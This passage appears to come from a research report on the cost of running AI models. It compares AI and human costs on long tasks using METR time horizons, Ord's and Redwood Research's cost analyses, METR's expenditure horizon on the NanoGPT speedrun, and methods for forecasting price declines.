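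Two of the implied factors lie above the direct estimates' 90% intervals, so those intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of regression direction. The true rate probably lies between the two estimates. Roodman's 13× falls between them on all three benchmarks.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Much of the growth in spending came with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (RL). In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of much longer answers, and that users pay for the extra length every time they use the model.

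Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. He plotted the score of each Sonnet 3.7 setting against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the points. The older model scored slightly below the line at the same number of tokens. He attributed that gap to training and the rest of the rise in score to longer answers.

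| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers on the MATH problems used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Ord notes that a straight line can't be accurate near 0% or 100%, and that using one exaggerates the AIME result. When he used an S-shaped curve instead, he still attributed most of the gain to longer answers. The comparison covers only two models, both from the same company.

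Two and a half weeks later, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared the effect of extra computation in training with its effect in use. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of AIME scores, one against RL training and the other against computation per answer. Over a roughly 100× increase in each, more computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line was half as steep, so Ord calculated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times (100 × 100) as much training. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's training curve for o3, the next model, whose score rose from 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000×.

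RL was still good value at first, because it started as a tiny part of the cost of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times what it would be without any RL. Once RL costs as much as the rest of training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord took a chart from xAI as a sign that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025.

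If more RL becomes too expensive, longer answers are the main remaining way to get better results from more computation. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford preprint of the essay, predicts that most future gains from this approach will need orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens. A company pays for a training run once, so a $100 million run adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer if the company sells a billion answers, and 1 cent if it sells 10 billion. It pays for extra thinking on every answer, so that cost per answer doesn't fall as it sells more.

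### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer answers, and that users pay for those answers each time. It disputes how long the cost lasts and how well anyone knows the returns to RL.

The main evidence on how fast the cost of reaching a given score falls is a pair of results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort scored about 27% and wrote about 43 million output tokens. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about 5× a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at 5× to 10× a year. At 10× a year, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

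Epoch AI notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the o1 charts' horizontal axes and that the slopes are based on a handful of points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one RL study at much smaller scale, one method gained more than twice as much as another from each increase in training. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of its costs.

Epoch AI also gives reasons to doubt its own trend. Very small models may never have strong general abilities, and small models that train on the answers of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Kaliaperumal gives an example from July 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna beat GPT-5.5, an OpenAI flagship eleven weeks older, on 9 of 23 benchmarks at a fifth of the token price. Those 9 included most of the benchmarks for professional and agentic work. But Luna scored only 41% on a test of finding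 information in very long documents, while GPT-5.5 scored 82%.

The FrontierMath comparison is also confounded, because the newer result comes from a full-sized model at low effort and the older one from a small model at high effort. McFadyen and colleagues ran three generations of models at high effort and found no significant fall in the tokens that newer models needed for the FrontierMath problems they could solve. They had only 12 problems, but the result suggests that much of the saving Epoch AI found came from the choice of model and setting. Newer models used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis and solved problems more reliably on five. Greater reliability lowers the cost-of-pass even when token use stays the same.

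#### What the evidence supports

Ord showed that longer answers accounted for most of the gain in one early reasoning model, and Epoch AI showed that the cost of a given result falls quickly after a model first achieves it. The MIT figures for AIME fit both claims. Spending ten times as much buys a large gain at any one date, as Ord would expect, but the cost of the frontier models rose only about 2× a year because newer models reached the same scores for less. The high cost is therefore temporary for a buyer who needs a fixed score, but it recurs with each new record for a buyer who always wants the best model.

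Ord's prediction that further gains would need far more tokens has a mixed record so far. Fable 5.2 fits it, having used nearly four times as many output tokens on the Intelligence Index as the median model in Artificial Analysis's comparison. OpenAI's models don't fit it, since GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on coding with a third of the tokens, and in November all but one of the models on Artificial Analysis's frontier of score against output tokens were OpenAI's. Astra's higher token prices may mean that OpenAI built a larger model and moved some of the cost from the number of tokens to the price of each one. The 10,000× estimate for RL remains a rough reading of OpenAI's charts, and neither side has data from the newest models to test it.

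### Newer models gain more from extra computation

The cost of a record also depends on how much computation evaluators allow, and the limit matters more for newer models. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks, in skilled human time, that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50% time horizon. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened this horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. In an earlier AISI experiment on private cybersecurity tasks, newer models kept improving at high limits while older ones gained less.

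The gain from a larger token budget varies by benchmark. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder software engineering benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

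A token limit therefore affects the measured speed of progress as well as the scores. AISI found that, among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the lower limit will spend less but measure slower progress.

AISI reports its budgets in tokens, so their dollar cost depends on the mix of cached input, uncached input and output. At Fable 5.2's prices and the input-to-output ratio in Artificial Analysis's tests, a 50-million-token attempt would cost about $27 if all the input came from the cache and about $415 if none did. The 2.5-million-token attempt would cost between about $1.40 and $21.

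## Comparing AI and human costs on long tasks

An attempt that costs $27, or even $415, is good value if a person would need two weeks to do the task, but not if a person could do it in ten minutes. To find out whether AI is getting cheaper relative to people, researchers compare the cost of running a model on a task with the time the task takes a person.

### What a time horizon measures

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That is the person's working time, and agents usually finish much sooner.

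METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, or an expert's estimate if it has no reliable times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

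logit(*p*) = *a* − *b* × ln(*L*),

where *p* is the chance of success and *L* is the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which *p* is one half, which is e^(*a*/*b*). Every task contributes to *a* and *b*, so a success on an eight-hour task can lengthen a horizon of two hours.

METR normally gives each model enough tokens for its success rate to stop rising, so the published horizon shows what the model can do at almost any price. A chart of time horizons would therefore look the same whether AI's cost relative to people held steady or rose. Suppose horizons triple every year. If the AI cost of a task at the horizon also triples, it stays at the same fraction of the human cost. If it rises tenfold instead, AI becomes 3.3 times more expensive relative to people each year, and AI that started at a tenth of the human cost would exceed it in under two years.

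### Ord's hourly rates

In December 2025 Ord tried to find out which case was closer to the truth. He couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR sometimes stops a model as soon as it reaches its plateau and sometimes spends many times more than it needs. Instead he used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots time horizon against cost per task on logarithmic scales. METR draws each model's curve by setting a budget per task, counting every run that doesn't finish within it as a failure, and recalculating the horizon.

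The human line on this chart is almost straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten. A few rise again at the end because some models don't submit an answer until their budget has nearly run out.

Ord added lines of constant hourly cost. If a task at the horizon *h* costs *c*, the hourly cost is *r* = *c*/*h*, so

log *h* = log *c* − log *r*.

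Each hourly rate is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, and lower rates lie further to the left. The line that just touches a model's curve gives the model's lowest hourly cost, and Ord calls the point where they touch the sweet spot. Doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon below that point and less than doubles it above.

Ord put the start of the plateau at the point where the slope has fallen to 0.1, a threshold he admits is arbitrary. There, 10% more money lengthens the horizon by only about 1%, and doubling the budget lengthens it by about 7%.

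| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | tasks of about 45 minutes | about $13 |
| GPT-5 | tasks of 2 hours | about $120 |
| o3 | cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | best rate | $120 |

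GPT-5's two rates correspond to budgets of about $10 and $240 per task, so a budget about 25 times as large made the horizon only 2.7 times as long. For o3, the rate of $350 an hour means a budget of $525 for an attempt that fails half the time, compared with the $180 a person would charge for the task.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the cheapest point and at the start of the plateau. Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of AI agents was rising exponentially. If so, forecasts based on METR's trend would be too early for anyone whose use of AI agents is limited by cost.

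The conclusion depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5, whose costs are the least certain. METR didn't have proper price data for them when it made the chart, so it used the costs of o1, a particularly expensive model. Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models seemed to cost so much more than Anthropic's and xAI's, and suspected that their true costs were several times lower. If o3's true cost were a third of the estimate, it would be $117 an hour, just below the human rate. Ord also looked at a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars. Longer horizons still went with more tokens, but the gap between OpenAI's models and the others was smaller.

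Even if the figures were right, they would soon be out of date. At Roodman's rate of decline, 13× a year, $350 an hour would fall below $120 in about five months. At 5× a year, it would take about eight months.

### Cost ratios from individual runs

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of powerful AI, published a reply to Ord on 27 March 2026 that uses METR's records of individual runs to calculate cost ratios. A cost ratio is the cost of running an AI on a task divided by what a human would be paid to do it. If a person would charge $240 and running the model costs $12, the ratio is 5%.

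For each model, Redwood Research selected the tasks that the model had solved and that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its horizon. For frontier models, the median ratio of AI cost to human cost on these tasks was about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. At Ord's human rate of $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 an hour, about a hundredth of his figure for o3.

The reply also tests whether progress slows when spending is limited. For tasks of each length, Redwood Research estimated the chance that a model succeeds and the chance that a successful run costs less than the cap, then multiplied them:

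P(solved and affordable) = P(solved) × P(affordable, if solved).

The affordable horizon is the longest task length at which a model has at least a 50% chance of succeeding within the cost cap. If a model solves 70% of two-hour tasks and 80% of those successes come in under the cap, it succeeds within the cap 56% of the time, so two hours is within the affordable horizon. If it solves 60% of three-hour tasks and the same share of successes come in under the cap, the figure is 48%, so three hours is too long.

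With caps between a quarter and a thirty-second of the human cost, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as it did with no cap. But over a year, a horizon that doubles every 3.0 months grows 16-fold, while one that doubles every 3.3 months grows about 12-fold. The tightest caps also exclude some models, so the trends don't all describe the same models.

These caps are fractions of the human price, so permitted spending rises with task length. At $120 an hour, 1/32 of the human cost is $3.75 for a one-hour task and $45 for a 12-hour task. The result shows that models can solve longer tasks without costing a growing share of the human price, though the bills can still rise rapidly.

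### Why a budget divided by a horizon overstates the cost

Ord and Redwood Research started from METR's measurements of many of the same models. Their results differ mostly because Ord divided the budget per task by the horizon. The budget is the most that a model may spend on any one task, and a model normally spends much less than that on a task near its horizon.

Suppose a model solves most 90-minute tasks for about $1.50 each, and a few four-hour tasks for $10 each. With a budget of $2 per task, all the four-hour tasks count as failures, which pulls the fitted curve down and gives a horizon of one hour. With a budget of $10, the few it solves count as successes, and the horizon rises to 90 minutes. Dividing the $10 budget by the 90-minute horizon gives $6.67 an hour, but the solved tasks cost only $1 an hour at 90 minutes and $2.50 an hour at four hours.

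GPT-5 shows the same effect. In METR's data, its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Most of the further increase in its horizon, from about 2 hours to about 3.5, came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. When Redwood Research applied a version of Ord's method to its own data, the implied costs ranged from $5 to $59 an hour, or 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. Because the error varies this much between models, it can also create a false trend.

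Ord's division is more accurate for a buyer who can't tell when an attempt is failing. If GPT-5 fails half the time on a 90-minute task and every failure uses up a $10 budget, each success costs $1.29 plus an average of $10 for failed attempts. The total of $11.29 is about $7.50 per hour of human work, which is far above the median for successes but still about a sixteenth of the human rate.

### How solid is the 3% figure?

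#### Failed attempts

The 3% covers only successful runs. If half the attempts fail and a failure costs the same as a success, the cost-of-pass is 6% of the human price. If a failure costs ten times as much because the agent keeps going until it runs out of money, the cost-of-pass is 33%. When Redwood Research repeated the calculation with failures included, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were also expensive, and barely changed for most other models. The ratio still showed no upward trend.

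Both calculations assume that the buyer can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not have solved the tasks it always failed. A firm that can't tell these tasks apart in advance might try the model once on every task and give the failures to a person. At a 50% success rate, the attempts would cost 3% of what it would cost to have people do everything, and the human work would cost another 50%, for a total of 53% plus the cost of checking the answers. Making the model free would cut that total only to 50%. At this stage, a higher success rate would save the firm far more than cheaper tokens would.

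Retries also work better when the model gets feedback on whether its answer was correct. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, with and without this feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the extra submissions raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Software often comes with tests that provide feedback cheaply, so METR's tasks are a favourable case for retries.

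#### Estimated prices

METR's data give only the total number of tokens in each run, so Redwood Research priced them at the simple average of the input and output prices, as though half the tokens were output. But most of an agent's tokens are input, and much of that input is read from the cache at a lower price. The 40-step GPT-6.2 Astra job priced earlier used 2.46 million tokens and cost $2.54. At the average of Astra's input and output prices, $24 per million tokens, it would seem to cost $59.

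The method could therefore greatly overstate costs. Redwood Research found its estimates reasonable when it compared them with the exact costs METR had recorded, perhaps because METR's totals leave out much of the rereading, but it checked only a few tasks. The estimates also use OpenRouter's prices, which were too high for at least one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at twice what Anthropic charged. Both errors would make the true ratio lower than 3%. If agents reread more on longer tasks, the overestimate would also grow over time and could hide a falling ratio.

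#### Different agent software

The software that gives an agent its tools, manages its history and determines when it stops can considerably change how many tokens the agent uses. METR chooses this software separately for each model after trying it on practice tasks. Redwood Research had no data from runs that all used the same software, but argued that the differences would have to change costs manyfold to affect the trend.

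That is probably right for the general picture, since the horizons in the data grew from minutes to hours. It matters more for explaining the result. If better software cut token use to a third while the models needed three times as many tokens, the ratio would stay flat. A buyer gets both changes and can ignore the difference, but a forecaster would want to know how much more the software can improve.

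#### The human side

The human cost in the denominator also has errors. METR thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the people it hires know less about the project than someone who works on it every day. If that person would take half as long, an AI-to-human cost ratio of 3% becomes 6%. Counting an equally expensive failure for each success doubles it again, to 12%. METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most work, with success criteria that a computer can check. Agents do substantially worse when a person judges the result as a whole.

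The difficulty of a task for AI rises unevenly with the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have helped keep down the ratio of AI to human cost. If a 30-minute task is about as hard for a model as a 2-minute one and needs about as many tokens, a person still charges 15 times as much for it. The early part of the trend could then look flat or falling even if models had become no more economical.

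None of these problems is nearly large enough to close the gap between 3% and 100%, at least for software tasks with clear goals. The evidence that the ratio isn't rising is weaker, because the errors could differ between old and new models, but METR's run data show no sign of a rise.

### Larger tasks and heavier spending

The cost of running a model can rise because it does more work or because the same work costs more. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that only the second threatens to make AI uneconomical. He plots task length against cost, as METR does, but divides the cost by what a person would charge for the same task. A model that does longer tasks at the same fraction of the human cost moves straight up the chart, while one that needs a larger fraction to do longer tasks moves up and to the right.

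Suppose this year's model does one-hour tasks for $4 each, when a person would charge $120, and next year's does eight-hour tasks.

| | Cost to the model | Cost to a person | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year, one-hour task | $4 | $120 | 3.3% |
| Next year, eight-hour task, same effort per hour | $32 | $960 | 3.3% |
| Next year, eight-hour task, ten times the effort per hour | $320 | $960 | 33% |

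In the middle row, the model costs eight times as much as before but is still as cheap relative to a human, so the same improvement could happen again the following year. In the last row, another year like it would raise the cost to more than three times the human price.

Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 mostly resembled the middle row. He allows for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably gained a lot by using far more computation relative to human cost. His charts use invented data, so they illustrate his argument but don't test it.

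METR's cost ratios and AISI's token counts both support him. In AISI's counts, token use rises five- to tenfold when the human time rises tenfold, so the model's cost as a fraction of the human cost stays level or halves. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reliably solved more tasks than older ones on all six benchmarks where they compared them, and that the newly solved tasks tended to be the harder ones on four of the six.

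Extra spending still buys something. AISI's 20-fold increase in its token limit made the tasks that the best models could usually complete about seven times as long, so the human cost of the work also grew sevenfold. About a factor of seven of the larger budget therefore went on larger tasks, and nearly a factor of three was heavier spending per hour of human work. At Fable 5.2's prices and $120 an hour for the person, the limit rose from between 0.6% and 9% of the human cost to between 1.6% and 25%. (These are budgets, like Ord's, so the models probably spent less on most tasks.)

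Redwood Research concludes that higher spending could only make automation arrive sooner, because current trends don't depend on it. The gain would be limited, though, and would happen only once. In Greenblatt's example, past a certain point, a model needs eight times the computation to double its horizon. The human cost only doubles, so the ratio of AI cost to human cost quadruples each time. Starting from 3%, it would rise to 12%, 48% and then 192%. Spending up to the human price would therefore add about two and a half doublings, or seven or eight months of ordinary progress at three months per doubling. A company might pay more than the human price when it needs the work done quickly, but most wouldn't for routine work.

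### The expenditure horizon

As models improve, horizons are becoming harder to use for cost comparisons. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An hourly cost calculated from that horizon has the same twelvefold range, even if the price is known exactly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, also describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

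In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for work where the result can be a little better or a lot better, such as making a program faster. It gives a person and an agent the same budget and compares how much each improves the result. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well:

expenditure horizon = the largest *x* for which *s*_agent(*x*) ≥ *s*_human(*x*),

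where *s* is the improvement that a budget of *x* dollars buys. Beyond that budget, a person gives better value. The budget covers everything the work needs, including experiments, and an agent gets credit for partial progress where a pass-or-fail task would give none.

#### What a 1% gain costs a person

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Contestants set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

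To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. Together, these records made training 9.8% faster and took about 140 hours, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were lower than the contestants' own, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. From the combined evidence, METR estimated about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

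The figure is uncertain. The correction factor comes from six records, and its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. The hours exclude time spent on the research papers that inspired some of the records. They also exclude background thinking, which one contestant put at about 500 hours over the year, while METR estimates a total of 1,650 hours for the entire contest. The price also depends on the stage of the contest. Before the nineteenth record, when contestants could import known techniques, a 1% gain cost only about $200.

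#### What the agents achieved

METR started six models from the 78th record, set in March 2026, when training took about 85 seconds. Each run lasted up to five days and cost about $10,000, and experiments usually made up 70% to 90% of that cost. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants will find some that look faster by luck. METR therefore reran the promising solutions at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

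| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human labor. If people are 2.5 times cheaper than METR assumes, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. Its experiments made even its early gains expensive, so a cheaper person overtakes it almost immediately. At the lowest human price, the two models also swap ranks. METR still considers the horizon useful for comparing models because their ranking mostly holds, but $3,300 is a very rough estimate of the point at which to hire a person instead.

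Opus 4.8 made training only about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have charged about $3,750 for Opus's improvement, so the full $10,000 run cost about 2.7 times as much. This ratio overstates the AI's cost, as dividing a full budget by a horizon does, because METR kept the agents working long after most of their progress had stopped. Even so, it is far above the 3% on METR's software tasks, where tokens are the main cost and the agent only has to reach a known standard. In the speedrun, people had already found the easy gains, and every new idea needed expensive tests.

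The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected some changes as brittle, such as one that stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target. Many of the acceptable changes were small adjustments to settings, but the maintainer singled out GPT-5.5's rewrite of the program that loads the training data as the kind of good idea people contribute.

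#### When to switch to a person

An agent's expenditure horizon is the break-even point at which the agent and a person achieve the same gain for the same money. A sensible buyer would stop spending on the agent well before that point. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% gain for $800 and a 1.2% gain for $3,000, while a person charges $2,500 per 1%. The expenditure horizon is $3,000, because either could achieve 1.2% for that amount. But the agent's last 0.2% costs $2,200, and a person would charge $500 for it. The buyer should spend $800 on the agent, which saves $1,700 on the first 1%, and then hire the person for any further gain.

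Running the agent again for another $800 wouldn't save as much as the first run did. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon runs out of them, and a second run mostly finds the same ones. For this reason METR expects shorter horizons on problems where other agents have already worked. An AI set one of the records before the 78th, so the measured horizons may be slightly too short. A person and an agent working together might also do better than either alone, but METR's experiment didn't test that.

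METR (2026) compared several such measures in a separate note and identified cases where the expenditure horizon fails. If the human and agent curves have similar slopes, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. If the agent does better at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value. The ratio of human cost to agent cost for the same result, which is the inverse of the cost ratio, still works in that case. All six models in the speedrun predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so their horizons describe an earlier generation.

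## Testing whether a price trend predicts

Cost ratios and expenditure horizons describe what AI costs today. An employer who wants to know when a $30 task will cost 50 cents needs a forecast, and forecasters usually make one by extending a line fitted to past prices. The line can fit those prices closely and still forecast badly, because its slope was chosen to match them. A backtest checks the forecast against prices that were not used in the fit. The forecaster fits the trend using only the prices available at some past date, then compares the forecast with what happened.

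### Backtesting one GPQA score

Epoch AI gives six prices for matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, which is enough for a small backtest. The last is $0.12 per million tokens, on 13 December 2024. The table shows the price a forecaster would have predicted for that day by drawing a line through only the earlier prices.

| Last price used | Prices in the fit | Variation in log price that the line explains | Price-fall factor | Forecast for December 2024 | Error |
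|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2023 | 2 | 100% | 4.1× | $3.16 | 26 times too high |
| 26 February 2024 | 3 | 96% | 6.3× | $1.60 | 13 times too high |
| 4 March 2024 | 4 | 62% | 25× | $0.18 | 1.5 times too high |
| 10 May 2024 | 5 | 69% | 76× | $0.038 | about a third of the true price |

Lines that fitted past prices better gave worse forecasts. The perfect fit in the first row means nothing, because any two points lie on a line. The 96% in the second row comes from a coincidence. The first three prices were $37.50, $15 and $6, so each new model cost exactly 40% as much as the last. A week later Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku at 50 cents, and the forecast for December dropped from $1.60 to 18 cents.

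By May 2024 the trend line's forecast was too low instead of too high. It extrapolated two steep drops in ten weeks, but the price then barely moved for seven months. Predicting no change in May would have been off by less than 10%. The same rule in February would have given $6, which was 50 times too high.

Four forecasts of one number can't show which method is best, because one may be close by luck. For example, Epoch AI's price series for GPT-3's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, contained three prices in March 2023. They showed a fall of about 13× a year, which gave a forecast of 5.3 cents for October 2024. The actual price was 7 cents, so the forecast was close over 19 months. Adding two more prices, up to December 2023, raised the rate to 19× and lowered the forecast to 1.9 cents, just over a quarter of the actual price. The extra data made the forecast worse because the price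 fell more slowly once it was down to tens of cents.

### From a rate to a date

If a price falls by a constant factor *F* each year, then after *T* years it is the current price divided by *F*^*T*. Setting that equal to the target price and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

*T* = ln(current price / target price) / ln(*F*).

| Price-fall factor | Years until 10 times cheaper | Years until 100 times cheaper | Years until 1,000 times cheaper |
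|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 13× | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 40× | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.9 |

The time a price takes to fall by a given factor depends on the logarithm of the yearly rate, so disagreements about fast rates matter less than they seem to. Rates of 5× and 40× differ eightfold, but the waiting times differ only by a factor of 2.3. Disagreements about slow rates matter much more. Removing the benchmarks that models may have seen in training cut the yearly fall in one version of Zhu's index from 2.4× to 1.5×. A hundredfold fall would take about five years at 2.4× and more than eleven at 1.5×.

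By the same formula, if the true cost is *k* times the estimate, the target date is ln(*k*)/ln(*F*) years later than forecast. At 13× a year, a factor-of-two error shifts the date by about three months. Charging full price for cached input made one agent job look eight times as expensive as it was, which would put the forecast date almost ten months too late.

The formula is weakest in treating *F* as constant, because prices fall fastest while a score is new. If the decline slows steadily between Roodman and Bye's two rates, from 75× a year at first to 4.7× a year two years later, a new score gets 100 times cheaper in about 16 months, rather than the 21.5 months that 13× a year implies. A score that is already two years old would take three years, even if its price decline didn't slow any further.

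### Putting error bars on the date

A waiting time without error bars suggests more precision than the data can support. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) develops a simple way to add error bars and tests it on dozens of technologies.

They treat the logarithm of the price as a random walk with drift. If *y* is the log price, then in each period

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*),

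where μ is the average change and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The difference from a fitted line lies in what happens to the shocks. With a line, a surprisingly cheap model is a temporary deviation, and the forecast goes back to the line afterwards. In a random walk the shock is permanent, and the next forecast starts from the new price. This seems right for the cheapest way to reach a score, since buyers don't go back to paying more because a trend line says they should.

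The forecast for τ periods ahead is today's log price plus τ times the estimated drift. With *m* past changes, the estimated drift is the total change divided by *m*, so it depends only on the first and last prices. The forecast can go wrong in two ways.

- Shocks will arrive between now and the target date. They are independent, so their variances add up to σ²τ.
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/*m*. The forecast multiplies this mistake by τ, which makes its variance σ²τ²/*m*.

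Adding the two gives the error variance:

σ²(τ + τ²/*m*).

Shocks dominate at first. Once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, the uncertain drift matters more.

#### A worked case

This example uses 12 past quarters, an average price fall of 13× a year, and an illustrative σ of 0.5 per quarter, so a typical quarter's price differs from the trend by a factor of about 1.6. One year ahead, τ is 4 and the variance is 0.25 × (4 + 16/12), or 1.33. The standard deviation is 1.15, or a factor of about 3.2 in price. For a task that costs $1 today, the forecasts are as follows.

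| Time ahead | Central forecast | Range with about two chances in three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28 cents | 13 to 60 cents |
| 1 year | 7.7 cents | 2.4 to 24 cents |
| 2 years | 0.6 cents | 0.1 to 3.7 cents |

Suppose the buyer is waiting for the task to cost 1 cent, which the central forecast puts 21.5 months away. At that distance the standard deviation is 1.70, and the log price falls by 0.214 a month, so the date is uncertain by roughly 1.70/0.214, or about eight months either way. The dates when the edges of the forecast range cross 1 cent give a more accurate range of 15 to 32 months. The late side is longer because the uncertainty keeps growing while the buyer waits.

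Even this is too narrow for a 95% range, because σ is itself estimated from only 12 changes. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors then follow Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. Using that distribution, the 95% range for the 1-cent date runs from about 11 months to almost five years.

The value of 0.5 is illustrative but has some support. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster price falls also have more erratic ones. One of their two fitted curves, applied to a fall of 13× a year, gives a yearly standard deviation of almost exactly 1, or 0.5 per quarter if the quarters are independent. The other, a straight line, gives nearly twice as much and would widen the range from 15–32 months to 11–51 months. Both are big extrapolations, because the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, got about 2.3 times cheaper a year.

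A fast trend makes future prices harder to predict, but it can make it easier to predict when a price will reach a given level. Solar module prices fell about 10% a year with a yearly standard deviation of 0.15, so next year's solar price is far easier to forecast than next year's AI price. But solar prices take about seven years to halve, and the halving date is uncertain by around four years either way. The error in a predicted date depends on the size of the shocks relative to the trend, and in the worked case the trend is large.

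### How such forecasts did for other technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with price records for 66 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels, beer and milk, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For every possible year in each record, they estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast all the later prices up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with real prices.

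The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been at every distance. Farmer and Lafond explain the excess by assuming that surprises partly carry over, so a price that falls unusually fast one year tends to fall somewhat faster than average the next. To match the errors, 63% of each year's surprise had to carry over to the following year. Their direct estimate from the individual price records was only about 25%, too low to explain the errors, so the adjustment isn't fully settled. If AI prices carry over 63% of each quarter's surprise, the worked case's range of 15 to 32 months widens to 14 to 37.

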